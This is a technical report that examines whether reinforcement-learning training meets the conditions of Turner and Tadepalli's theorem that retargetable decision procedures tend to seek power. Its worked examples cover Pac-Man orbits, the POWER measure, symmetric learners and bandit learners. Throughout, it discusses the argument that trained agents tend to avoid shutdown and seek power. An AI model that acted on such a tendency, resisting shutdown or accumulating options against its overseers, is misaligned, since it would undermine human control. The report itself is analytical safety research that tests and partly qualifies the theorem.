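# Do Reinforcement-Learning Agents Trained by Gradient Descent Meet the Conditions of Parametric Retargetability?

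## Reward-trained agents and the claim that retargetable procedures seek power

A decision procedure takes in settings and produces a choice. Roughly, it is parametrically retargetable if rearranging its settings can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) introduced the idea in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and proved that such a procedure picks from the larger set under most arrangements of its settings. They also suggested that advanced reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train agents, is a procedure of this kind. An agent can often reach the larger set only by surviving and keeping its options open, so they warned that sufficiently capable training methods will tend to produce agents that seek power.

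The proof holds for any procedure that meets its conditions. Whether the training of real agents meets them depends on how rewards change an agent's behaviour.

### How rewards shape a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of steps. The situation at each step is the state. Often the agent receives only an observation, a partial or noisy view of the state, such as the corridor ahead in a maze. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network. A run of the task, or episode, ends when the agent enters a terminal state, such as "game over". If the agent sees the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, the task is called a Markov decision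 process, or MDP.

Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 to an agent that needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs seventeen. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A computer can calculate an optimal policy directly for a small MDP with known rules. In most tasks of practical interest, the rules are unknown or there are too many states, so the agent has to learn from experience.

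Policy-gradient methods are one common way to do this. The oldest and simplest, REINFORCE, runs an episode with the current policy and then changes the network's weights w by the rule

w ← w + η · Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ · Gₖ · ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step k, and moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log π makes that action more probable. Gₖ is the return from step k onward, and η is a small step size. The update therefore raises the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to the return that followed, and lowers it if that return was negative.

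Suppose, for example, that a policy makes a single decision with three possible results, worth 10, 5 and 0, and initially gives each a probability of one third. It stores a score for each result and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total). If the agent gets the result worth 10, an update with a step size of 0.03 adds 0.2 to that result's score and subtracts 0.1 from each of the others, which raises the chance of repeating the result from 33 to 40 per cent. If the agent had instead got the result worth 5, that result's probability would have risen to 37 per cent. Getting the result worth 0 would have left the policy unchanged. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average of 5, so a result worth 0 counts as −5 and becomes less likely after the agent gets it.

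This procedure does not guarantee that training ends at an optimal policy. The gradient is only a local direction, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, and following it may lead to a policy that small changes cannot improve but a large change could. The update also depends on what the agent did, so if the agent never tries the result worth 10, that number is never used in the calculation.

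The reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier on the change to the weights, and an ordinary policy network no longer uses it once training stops. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, Turner argued from this that people are usually wrong to think of reward as what the trained agent wants. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever internal routines led it to recognise and collect trash, and those routines need not amount to a desire for reward. Turner and Tadepalli accept the point in a footnote and concede that they use "reward function" loosely when they speak of an agent's goals. The concession does not undermine their theorem, which requires that a different reward lead to different behaviour, whatever the agent wants.

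### Three ways for a game of Pac-Man to end

Turner and Tadepalli introduce their result with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game at a cherry or at an apple. A utility function assigns a number to each of these three final outcomes and serves as the reward function here. If death is assigned 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a decision-maker that always brings about the outcome with the highest number goes left and dies.

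The same three numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Together, the six resulting utility functions are called the orbit of the original utility function.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | dies |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | dies |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | survives |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | survives |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | survives |
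| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | survives |

Survival is optimal in four of the six rows. The theorem relies on matching rows rather than counting them, because matching still works when the rows can't all be listed. Swapping the numbers for death and the cherry in the first row gives the third row, where the cherry is optimal. Swapping death and the apple instead gives the last row, where the apple is optimal. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fourth and the fifth. Each arrangement that makes death optimal therefore yields two that make survival optimal, and all four of these are different, so at least twice as many arrangements favour survival as favour death.

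Any three different numbers would give the same split as 10, 5 and 0, because the split comes from having two outcomes on one side and one on the other. With one fatal outcome and ninety-nine others, the same chooser would die under one arrangement in a hundred.

### Why the larger set counts as power

Call the fatal outcome set A and the two fruits set B. Pac-Man can reach B only by staying alive, and a living Pac-Man still has a choice to make, while a dead one has none. The reading of B as the powerful option goes back to Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which reached its conference version in 2021. They took from philosophy the view that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and turned it into a quantity that one can calculate for any state s of an MDP:

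POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return an agent could get from s under a reward function R, and E is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose its starting state, and the factor in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two such states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Adding a third such state to choose from would raise this to 3/4.

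The 2025 paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes the same connection in everyday terms. An agent that survives keeps at least some power to pursue its goals, and it gains more power from resources, information and better cognitive abilities.

This definition of power is broad. Pac-Man seeks power in this sense when he turns right, because doing so keeps more options open. Seizing control from people would also count if it opened up more options, but so would many harmless actions, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower anyone else. The word "most" also needs care, because the count gives every arrangement of the numbers equal weight, whereas designers choose reward functions on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, but added that designers may still find it hard to pick out the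 arrangements that carry no incentive towards harmful power-seeking.

### From optimal policies to anything that can be redirected

The 2021 theorem applies to optimal policies in finite MDPs. If one set of long-run futures contains a relabelled copy of another, then, under some further conditions on the environment, at least as many permutations of any reward function make the first set optimal as make the second optimal. A shutdown state leads nowhere else, while the rest of an environment usually offers many places to settle, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues recognised that the theorem's reliance on optimality was a weakness, since even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in large environments. The proof had needed optimality only to ensure that moving the high reward from one outcome to another moved the agent's choice with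 it, and many far-from-optimal procedures also have this property. In the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced optimality with this property. They also showed that more ways of redirecting an agent make the tendency stronger, which the earlier paper had left as an open question. With n suitable permutations, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man table, n is 2.

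The argument applies even to idealised choosers with little rationality. An agent that brings about the outcome with the lowest utility also survives in four of the six arrangements. One that picks a final outcome at random survives two times in three, whatever the utilities. Turner and Tadepalli include a chooser with no utilities, only a dial marked 1 to 6, that dies at 1 and survives at every other setting. When the dial is at 1, swapping 1 with any other number makes the chooser survive. The argument fails for a "stubborn" chooser that dies whatever its settings, because no permutation of them changes the outcome.

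All these choosers select among outcomes, which is a stronger assumption than it looks, because an agent must already be competent enough to bring about the outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli compare picking a random final outcome and steering towards it to driving to a random destination, and pressing random buttons to turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man agent that presses random buttons will probably meet a ghost early on, however many fruits lie further along.

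### The step to reinforcement learning

For a trained network, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy that training produces. Training takes in a reward function and, because it involves chance, can produce many different policies. Each policy leads to some outcomes more often than others. Averaging over the policies gives the probability that training on this reward yields an agent that ends up in A, and likewise for B. The theorem requires that permuting the reward change these probabilities in the way its formal conditions specify.

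Nobody can write down these probabilities for a large network as one can for a dial with six settings, so Turner and Tadepalli argue semi-formally about advanced reinforcement learning. They reason that a good training algorithm can produce agents that clean rooms or agents that do something else, depending on the reward, so better algorithms should be more retargetable. Their main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. If an algorithm is too weak to find a way out of the first room, no reward placed beyond that room can get it to train an agent to leave, whereas a stronger algorithm can learn from such a reward. They then speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals in a highly capable agent. If that is right, they conclude, advanced reinforcement learning will train power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function.

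The argument is plausible, but it infers how a training run responds to permuted rewards from what a good algorithm can achieve. Real training lasts a limited number of episodes and learns only from the states the agent visits. It stores behaviour in weights that many situations share, and it starts from a single random draw of those weights. Any of these could leave the policy unchanged when the rewards are permuted, or change it in a way that doesn't match the permutation. If that happened often enough, and in the wrong direction, the counting argument would fail.

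### Retraining, new goals and internal edits

Researchers describe three situations as redirecting or retargeting an agent, and evidence from one does not necessarily apply to the others.

When Turner and Tadepalli discuss reinforcement learning, they have in mind retraining on a new reward. The reward function is the setting that varies, the whole of training is the decision procedure, and each new reward function produces a new policy. A direct test would train agents on a reward function and on its permutations, many times each, and compare where the agents end up.

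Another way to retarget a trained agent is to give it a new goal. Murphy describes goal-conditioned policies, which receive a goal g alongside the state s. In the simplest version, the agent is trained on many values of g and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the state specified by g. After training, changing g is enough to redirect the agent, and its weights stay fixed. The theorem can cover such an agent, since it requires only some setting that one can permute. But its conclusion would then be about most goals a user might enter, not about what most training rewards produce.

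Finally, researchers can edit a network's activations (the internal values it computes while it runs), as they have done to steer a maze-solving network. This involves no new reward or goal input, but the person making the edit has to discover which activations matter.

An agent may be redirectable in one way but not in another. A policy stored as a table of one action per state has no goal input or internal activity to edit, yet retraining may redirect it easily. Conversely, a network that follows every goal it receives could come from a training process that would have produced much the same network under many permuted rewards. The claim about advanced reinforcement learning depends on retraining. If a network responds to a new goal or an edit, its target must depend on something that can be changed separately from its general skill. This makes it more plausible that a different reward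 would have set a different target, but only training with that reward can establish it.

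## What the retargetability conditions require of a training process

Turner and Tadepalli state their conditions for a function f that takes a set of outcomes and a parameter θ and returns a number. For a Pac-Man chooser, f is the probability that the chooser picks an outcome from the set. For reinforcement learning, f has to summarize everything that happens between the choice of a reward function and the behaviour of the trained agent.

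### From a reward function to two probabilities

Take θ to be a reward function and hold the rest of the training process fixed: the algorithm, the network's architecture, the environment and the number of episodes. Chance enters through the starting weights, the exploratory actions and often the environment itself, so θ fixes only a probability distribution over policies. Each policy in turn produces a distribution over trajectories, the sequences of observations and actions that make up an episode. Turner and Tadepalli merge the two distributions into one:

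P(A | θ) = Σ_π Pr(π | θ) · Pr(A | π)

Here Pr(π | θ) is the probability that training on θ produces the policy π, and Pr(A | π) is the probability that an episode played by π falls in A. The function f is now P, and a reward function favours A if P(A | θ) is greater than P(B | θ).

Suppose 60 per cent of training runs on a reward function produce a Pac-Man agent that always runs into the ghost, and the other 40 per cent produce one that does so 30 per cent of the time. The probability of running into the ghost, P(A | θ), is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. If every surviving agent reaches a fruit, the probability of reaching one, P(B | θ), is 0.28. Death is therefore more likely than reaching a fruit under this reward function, even though 40 per cent of runs produce an agent that usually survives.

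Differences between runs do not violate any condition, because P already averages over random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of each run. But they make the conditions harder to test, since one trained agent is not enough to tell which set a reward function makes more likely. If the true value of P is 0.72, about twenty runs with one episode each should put the estimate two standard errors above one half, compared with about 2,500 runs if the true value is 0.52.

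### The two definitions

The simpler definition asks for a single permutation. The function f is simply retargetable from A to B if some permutation φ turns every A-favouring parameter into a B-favouring one:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ), for every θ

The same φ has to work for every θ that favours A. For the utility-maximising Pac-Man, the φ that swaps the values of death and the cherry works. This guarantees only that, in every orbit, at least as many settings favour B as favour A. The split could be even, for example, if the game had one ghost and one cherry. Swapping their values would then flip the choice in both directions, and half the arrangements would favour death.

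The second definition gives a larger majority. Let Θ be the set of allowed parameters. The function f is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, one can choose n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every A-favouring setting θ in that orbit:

- Each permutation flips the choice, so f(B | φᵢ·θ) > f(A | φᵢ·θ).
- Each permuted setting φᵢ·θ is still in Θ.
- Two different permutations never lead to the same setting, even from different starting points. If θ and θ′ both favour A and i ≠ j, then φᵢ·θ ≠ φⱼ·θ′.

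*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) restates these conditions for the case most relevant here, where θ lists one reward for each state and a permutation moves rewards between states.

The swap only has to change which probability is larger. If training on θ gives 0.72 for A and 0.28 for B, then 0.49 for A and 0.51 for B after the swap would be enough.

The requirement that permuted settings stay in Θ matters when some reward functions are ruled out. Suppose a designer would never make the apple the best outcome, which removes two of the six Pac-Man arrangements. Swapping death with the apple would then turn a utility function that ranks death best into a forbidden one. Death can still be swapped with the cherry, and the four allowed arrangements split evenly between those that rank death best and those that rank survival best. Designers restrict rewards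 in this way whenever they reward a few features instead of individual states. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, an Atari agent earns a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet it holds, so the only permutations are the 24 ways of shuffling those four amounts.

Distinctness looks like a technicality, but the count can go wrong without it. An appendix to the same paper has a table of choices that shows how. The three Pac-Man outcomes get the values 1, 2 and 3, and the chooser dies under three of the six arrangements:

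| Fatal arrangement (death, cherry, apple) | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

The chooser survives under every arrangement in the last two columns, so each swap turns every fatal arrangement into one the chooser survives. Those columns have six entries, but each arrangement appears twice, so there are three surviving arrangements and three fatal ones.

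### The counting proof

Fix one orbit. Let a be the number of its settings that favour A, and b the number that favour B. Apply φ₁ to all the A-favouring settings. One can always undo a permutation, so φ₁ never sends two settings to the same place, and the result is a batch of a different settings. By the conditions, all of them are allowed and all favour B. Applying φ₂ to the same A-favouring settings gives another batch of a settings that favour B, and so on up to φₙ. Distinctness keeps the batches from overlapping. The B-favouring settings therefore include n separate batches of size a, which gives

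b ≥ n · a

This is Theorem 3.6 of the 2022 paper. The proof does not depend on how f works internally, so it covers a utility maximiser, a dial and, if the conditions hold, a trained neural network.

The share of B-favouring settings follows by division. The fraction b/(a + b) rises with b, so it is smallest when b is exactly n · a:

b/(a + b) ≥ na/(a + na) = n/(n + 1)

One suitable permutation guarantees half, two guarantee two thirds, four guarantee 80 per cent and ninety-nine guarantee 99 per cent.

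These shares leave out ties. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes whose value meets a threshold. With values of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, two outcomes are acceptable. In four of the six arrangements, death is one of them, so death and survival each have a probability of one half. In the other two, death is worth 0 and the satisficer certainly survives. The theorem holds because no arrangement favours death, but only a third of the arrangements strictly favour survival. When Turner and Tadepalli state the share for a whole orbit, they count ties on B's side. Trained agents can also produce ties. If both A and B are too hard for training ever to reach, both have a probability of zero.

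### Training processes that break the conditions

The stubborn chooser fails because, in an orbit of six settings, a is 6 and b is 0. A training process would fail in the same way if every reward function produced an agent that ran into the ghost, perhaps because the algorithm was too weak to find the fruit.

However, a process that ignores its rewards and always favours B meets the conditions, because they apply only to settings that favour A and this process has none. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent that picks one of five buttons at random, where A contains one button and B the other four. The chance of B is 4/5 under every parameter, and they call the procedure trivially retargetable. The formal term is broader than the ordinary word "retarget", because it covers processes that nobody can redirect. Insensitivity to reward can violate the conditions only when training produces policies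 that favour A regardless of reward.

The all-zero reward function is a subtler problem. Under the REINFORCE rule, every weight update is proportional to the return, so with zero reward the weights never change and the final policy is the initial one. If that policy presses buttons more or less at random and soon dies, training with zero reward favours A. Permuting the all-zero function leaves it unchanged, so its orbit contains no other reward function and no permutation can make training favour the alternative. The same is true of any reward function that assigns the same number to every state, if training on it leads to A.

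Because the definition covers every orbit, one such reward function makes the whole training process non-retargetable. But the proof deals with each orbit separately, so dropping that reward function from Θ preserves the conclusion for the rest. Similarly, in their item-collecting example, Turner and Tadepalli assume that all the items have positive and different values. They note that constant values would leave behaviour to the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in leaning towards some policies over others.

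Failing the conditions does not refute the tendency either. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as sufficient, and a contrived Pac-Man chooser shows that it is not necessary. With the values of death, cherry and apple listed in that order, this chooser dies under (10, 5, 0) and (0, 10, 5) but survives under the other four arrangements, the same four-to-two split as for the utility maximiser. Only the three pairwise swaps turn both fatal arrangements into surviving ones, and all their results fall on the same three arrangements: (10, 0, 5), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10). Twofold retargetability would need two swaps that produce four different surviving arrangements between them, so this chooser does not have it.

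Finding a reward swap that leaves a trained agent's behaviour unchanged is therefore weak evidence against the theorem's conclusion. A researcher could test the conclusion directly by randomly permuting a reward function, training many agents on each permutation and counting how many permutations lead the agents to favour B.

### Symmetric learners

Nobody can check the conditions one reward function at a time in a large environment. Turner and Tadepalli get round this by using symmetry. Call a learner symmetric if relabelling the outcomes and their rewards together relabels its results in the same way:

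P(φ·X | φ·θ) = P(X | θ), for every set of outcomes X

A symmetric learner doesn't care which outcome has the name "cherry". It responds only to how the rewards are arranged over the options.

Suppose that φ exchanges pairs of outcomes, so that applying it twice changes nothing, and that it carries A to a set φ·A lying inside B. Swapping death with the cherry is an example. If θ favours A, then

P(B | φ·θ) ≥ P(φ·A | φ·θ) = P(A | θ) > P(B | θ) ≥ P(φ·A | θ) = P(A | φ·θ)

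Both "≥" steps hold because φ·A is part of B and so cannot be more probable than B. The equalities hold by the symmetry assumption, and the strict inequality holds because θ favours A. Together, these steps show that the permuted reward favours B, as the flip condition requires. The learner is n-fold retargetable if B contains n such copies of A, the swap for each copy leaves the other copies in place, and Θ contains every permutation of its members.

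This result covers any chooser whose decisions depend only on the expected utilities of its options. For example, one such chooser picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, it picks the best outcome 99.3 per cent of the time and the second best nearly all the rest. Renaming the outcomes doesn't change how often it errs, and two thirds of the arrangements still favour survival.

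Trained networks have no such guarantee. One fruit may be easier to reach than another, or look more like something the agent has already learned to approach, and then swapping their rewards does not simply swap the results. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes useful training processes as "often retargetable", which allows exceptions that the definition does not.

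### How many exceptions the count can absorb

Taken literally, the definition of n-fold retargetability is not met if even one of the chosen permutations fails to flip one A-favouring reward function. The counting proof requires less than this. The weaker condition below is this report's own deduction from that proof, and Turner and Tadepalli do not state it.

Suppose that, within an orbit, each of the n permutations fails on at most a share ε of the A-favouring settings. Failing means that the permuted setting does not favour B or is not allowed. Suppose also that distinctness still holds. Each batch in the proof then contains at least (1 − ε) · a settings that favour B, and the batches still do not overlap. Adding them up gives

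b ≥ n(1 − ε) · a

and the guaranteed share of B-favouring settings, again leaving out ties, becomes

n(1 − ε) / (n(1 − ε) + 1)

If an orbit has four settings that favour A, applying four permutations to each gives sixteen results. When ε is 0.25, each permutation may fail on one setting, which leaves at least twelve different settings that favour B against four that favour A. The guaranteed share that favours B falls from 80 to 75 per cent.

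| Permutations (n) | No failures | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | Majority guaranteed if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 33% | never |
| 2 | 67% | 60% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 67% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | 87% | 82% | 0.89 |
| 99 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 0.99 |

A large n can therefore make up for permutations that often fail. If ninety-nine permutations can move the reward out of A, half of them can fail on any given setting with little effect on the guarantee. If there is only one permutation, any failure removes the guarantee of even an equal split, though the actual split may be better than the guaranteed one.

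Overlaps weaken the bound similarly. If up to m different permutations can lead to the same B-favouring setting, the right-hand side must be divided by m. In the table of fatal arrangements above, n and m are both 2 and nothing fails to flip, so the bound is b ≥ a, which matches the three-against-three split.

The share ε refers to a single orbit. If an experimenter samples reward functions from all orbits and finds that a swap fails a quarter of the time, that figure is an average, and every swap could still fail in some orbits. Even if there are few such orbits, they might matter disproportionately if they contain the reward functions that people actually use.

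### From a count to a probability

Converting even an exact count of settings into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each setting is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* assumes a symmetric distribution over utility functions, in which any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any of its permutations. If a reward function came from such a distribution, all the members of its orbit would be equally likely. Ties aside, the function would then favour B with a probability of at least n/(n + 1).

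That assumption amounts to complete ignorance about an agent's future goals, so it fits poorly with rewards written for particular tasks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection, that facts about most permutations are little help in predicting how a given agent will behave.

The batches in the proof limit how much the designers' preferences can change the answer. Suppose that no A-favouring reward function is more than k times as likely as any of the n reward functions that its permutations produce. Then B-favouring reward functions are, in total, at least n/k times as likely as A-favouring ones. If n is 4, designers would have to prefer some A-favouring rewards to their permuted versions by a factor of more than four before A could become the more likely result. That is not a large factor for people who choose rewards on purpose, but a factor of a million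 would be harder to reach by accident, so the size of n also matters here.

### Majorities that run in a circle

The word "most" has another weakness. Commenting on the paper at the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, a reader pointed out that the relation can run in a circle. The example is a three-by-three grid of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Dividing them by six turns them into the probabilities of three outcomes, X, Y and Z, under three settings of a dial:

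| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y at settings 2 and 3, Y is more likely than Z at settings 1 and 3, and Z is more likely than X at settings 1 and 2. Each comparison meets the conditions with n equal to 2. For instance, Y is more likely than X only at setting 1, and turning the dial to either of the other settings reverses the order. So X is more likely than Y at twice as many settings as Y is more likely than X, and the same is true of Y over Z and of Z over X. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle when voters compare three candidates two at a time.

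Averaged over the dial's settings, each outcome has a probability of one third. The circle arises because the count records only which outcome is more probable at each setting, not by how much. Y's probability exceeds X's by two sixths at setting 1, while X's exceeds Y's by one sixth at each of settings 2 and 3, so the margins cancel.

If the margins in favour of B are small, an agent can be more likely to end up in A even when most reward functions favour B. For example, a training process might have five possible reward functions, all in one orbit. One always leads to A, and each of the other four leads to B 51 per cent of the time and to A 49 per cent. If the permutations can move the first reward function to each of the others, the process is fourfold retargetable, and 80 per cent of its reward functions favour B. But an agent trained on one of the five, chosen at random, ends up in A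 59 per cent of the time.

To rule out such cases, the same comment proposes a stronger condition, scalar retargetability. If θ favours A by a margin c, so that f(A | θ) − f(B | θ) = c, then the permuted setting must favour B by at least c:

f(B | φ·θ) − f(A | φ·θ) ≥ c

The proof works as before, with margins in place of settings. The permutation pairs each A-favouring setting with its own B-favouring setting, whose margin is at least as large. The margins for B therefore add up to at least as much as the margins for A, so B is at least as probable as A on average over the orbit. The process with five reward functions fails this test because the permutation pairs a setting with a margin of 1.00 for A with one whose margin for B is only 0.02.

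Symmetric learners meet the scalar condition automatically. In the chain of inequalities above, P(B | φ·θ) is at least P(A | θ), and P(A | φ·θ) is at most P(B | θ), so the margin after the swap is at least as large as the margin before it. Counting and averaging also agree when exactly one of A and B is certain under every setting, as with a utility maximiser with no ties to break, because each margin is then either 1 or −1. They can disagree when a training process lacks symmetry and its results vary widely from run to run.

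*Natural Abstraction* (2023), a later post by the same reader, drops the "most" relation for this reason. The post is about which information about the world different agents would choose to keep. It compares the options by their average value, or their probability of being optimal, under symmetric distributions. Each option then has a single number, so the ranking cannot be circular. *Natural Abstraction* also describes a second circular case, which its author confirmed by computer, so the problem also occurs outside the grid of three outcomes.

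An experiment on real training can avoid the problem by recording how much P(A | θ) and P(B | θ) change when the rewards are swapped, as well as which ends up larger.

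## Learning from a limited number of trials

A symmetric training process meets the retargetability conditions however little the agent has learned. A process that starts with a bias towards A can still meet them once the agent has trained long enough to learn about the rewards and override the bias. Turner and Tadepalli use both arguments.

### Choices that depend only on expected utility

Their most general result about choosers, Theorem A.13, relies on symmetry. It covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. An option here is a lottery, a list x of the probabilities of each outcome, and its expected utility is

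x · u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d

Applying the same permutation to the outcomes in x and in u only reorders the terms of the sum, so such a chooser is symmetric. The n-fold tendency then follows as before, provided that B contains n copies of A and the swap for each copy leaves the menu of options as a whole unchanged.

This proviso is easy to break. Suppose Pac-Man can choose certain death but has imperfect control over which fruit he gets. If he heads for one fruit, he gets it 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Swapping death with the cherry would turn certain death into a certain cherry, which he cannot choose, so B contains no copy of A. If the three utilities are 10, 9 and 0, a utility maximiser would choose death under four of the six arrangements and fruit under only two. Death is the best option when it is worth 10, and also when it is worth 9, because the better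 fruit lottery is then worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8.

However, the theorem doesn't require a procedure that chooses well. It covers a procedure that draws k options at random and takes the best of them. With five options and k = 3, this procedure fails to draw the best option 51 per cent of the time, yet it still has the orbit-level tendency.

A learner also chooses from limited experience. Unlike this procedure, it may begin with estimates that favour particular options.

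### The five-armed bandit

Turner and Tadepalli analyse such a learner in a bandit problem. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that "bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and that the problem has only one state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull. This is simpler than full reinforcement learning, where rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them.

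The five arms stand for the five opening actions in Montezuma's Revenge. A contains arm 1, which is the action of climbing down the ladder, and B contains the other four. Each arm always pays the same reward. The agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each arm pays, and after pulling arm a and receiving reward r it makes the update

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The learning rate α is 1, so a single pull replaces an arm's estimate with its true reward. On each trial, the agent pulls the arm with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise pulls one of the other four at random. After T = 100 trials, training outputs a policy that always picks the arm with the highest estimate.

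Lemma C.1 of the paper gives a lower bound on the probability that the policy picks the best arm, if one arm pays strictly more than the rest:

1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

At worst, the agent pulls the best arm only when it explores, which happens with probability ε/4 on each trial. The probability that it pulls this arm at least once in T trials is therefore at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T. After 100 trials, this bound is 92 per cent if ε is 0.1, but only 22 per cent if ε is 0.01.

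The lemma assumes that one pull of the best arm is enough, but an untried arm could still have a starting estimate above the best arm's reward. An agent that usually pulls the arm with the highest estimate would soon pull the untried arm and correct its estimate, so this hardly affects the result at T = 100.

The lemma implies that the learner is fourfold retargetable (Proposition C.2). Suppose training favours arm 1 under some reward function. The rewards cannot all be equal, because symmetry would then give each arm a probability of 1/5 and B a total of 4/5. By similar reasoning, arm 1 must have a strictly higher reward than every other arm, so by the lemma training almost always ends with arm 1. Swapping the rewards of arm 1 and another arm i makes arm i the best, and training then almost always ends with arm i. The four possible swaps produce different reward functions, since each makes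 a different arm the best.

This result is about actions, and a larger set of actions need not lead to a larger set of futures. Turner and Tadepalli point out that if every first action except climbing down were fatal, a learner with this tendency would usually pick a fatal one. They consider retargetability over actions less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes. The bandit is still useful for studying how many trials the conditions require.

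The proof also has a gap. The setup allows any starting estimates, but the proof's symmetry arguments hold only if the estimates start out equal.

### Equal starting estimates

Suppose the estimates start out equal and the agent breaks ties at random. It can then tell the arms apart only by their rewards, so the learner is symmetric, a term that *On the complexity of All ε-Best Arms Identification* (2022) also uses for bandit algorithms of this kind. B contains four copies of A, one for each of the other arms, so the argument for symmetric learners shows that the process is fourfold retargetable for every T, including zero, without the lemma.

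For small T, the learner is retargetable only in the trivial sense. Let ε be 0.1, let the rewards be positive and all different, and let every estimate start at zero. The first pull is equally likely to be any arm. After that, an agent that has missed the best arm can find it only by exploring, with a chance of 0.025 per trial. The probability that training ends with the best arm is

1 − 0.8 × 0.975^(T−1)

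This first exceeds one half at T = 20. Before then, no reward function favours arm 1. From the twentieth trial on, a reward function favours arm 1 only if arm 1 gives the highest reward, as it does for one fifth of the reward functions in each orbit. The share that favours A therefore never exceeds the theorem's limit of 20 per cent.

### A head start for arm 1

This report's own calculation gives a different result when the learner starts with a preference for arm 1. ε is still 0.1 and the rewards are still positive and all different, but the agent pulls arm 1 once before the T trials begin, so its estimate of arm 1's reward is already correct. The other four estimates start far below zero, so the agent never prefers an untried arm. Except when exploring, it pulls arm 1 until it finds a better arm, and after that it never prefers arm 1 again.

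If arm 1 is the k-th best, there are k − 1 better arms, and the agent finds one of them with probability 0.025(k − 1) on each trial. The probability that training ends with arm 1 is therefore

(1 − 0.025(k − 1))^T

Five different rewards can go to the five arms in 120 ways, and arm 1 has each rank in 24 of them. A reward function favours arm 1 if the probability above is greater than one half.

| Trials (T) | Ranks at which training favours arm 1 | Share of each orbit favouring arm 1 | Settings favouring B for each one favouring A |
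|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 1st to 5th | 100% | 0 |
| 7–8 | 1st to 4th | 80% | 0.25 |
| 9–13 | 1st to 3rd | 60% | 0.67 |
| 14–27 | 1st and 2nd | 40% | 1.5 |
| 28 or more | 1st | 20% | 4 |

For the first six trials, the learner behaves like the stubborn chooser and will probably end training on arm 1, even if that arm gives the least reward. From trial 14, the learner favours B under most reward functions, and the fourfold tendency appears at trial 28.

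Between trials 14 and 27, most reward functions favour B even though the learner isn't simply retargetable. Any fixed permutation moves one particular arm's reward to arm 1. In some arrangements that reward is one of the two highest, and in those cases training still favours arm 1. At T = 14, 60 per cent of reward functions favour B, but an agent trained on a randomly chosen arrangement still has a 55 per cent chance of ending up with arm 1.

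The waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to the exploration rate. If ε is 0.01, the fourfold tendency doesn't appear until trial 277. Proposition C.2 uses 100 trials, after which 60 per cent of each orbit still favours arm 1. The proposition doesn't fix ε, so its claim to cover any starting estimates is too broad. With this head start and 100 trials, the proposition holds only if ε is above about 0.028.

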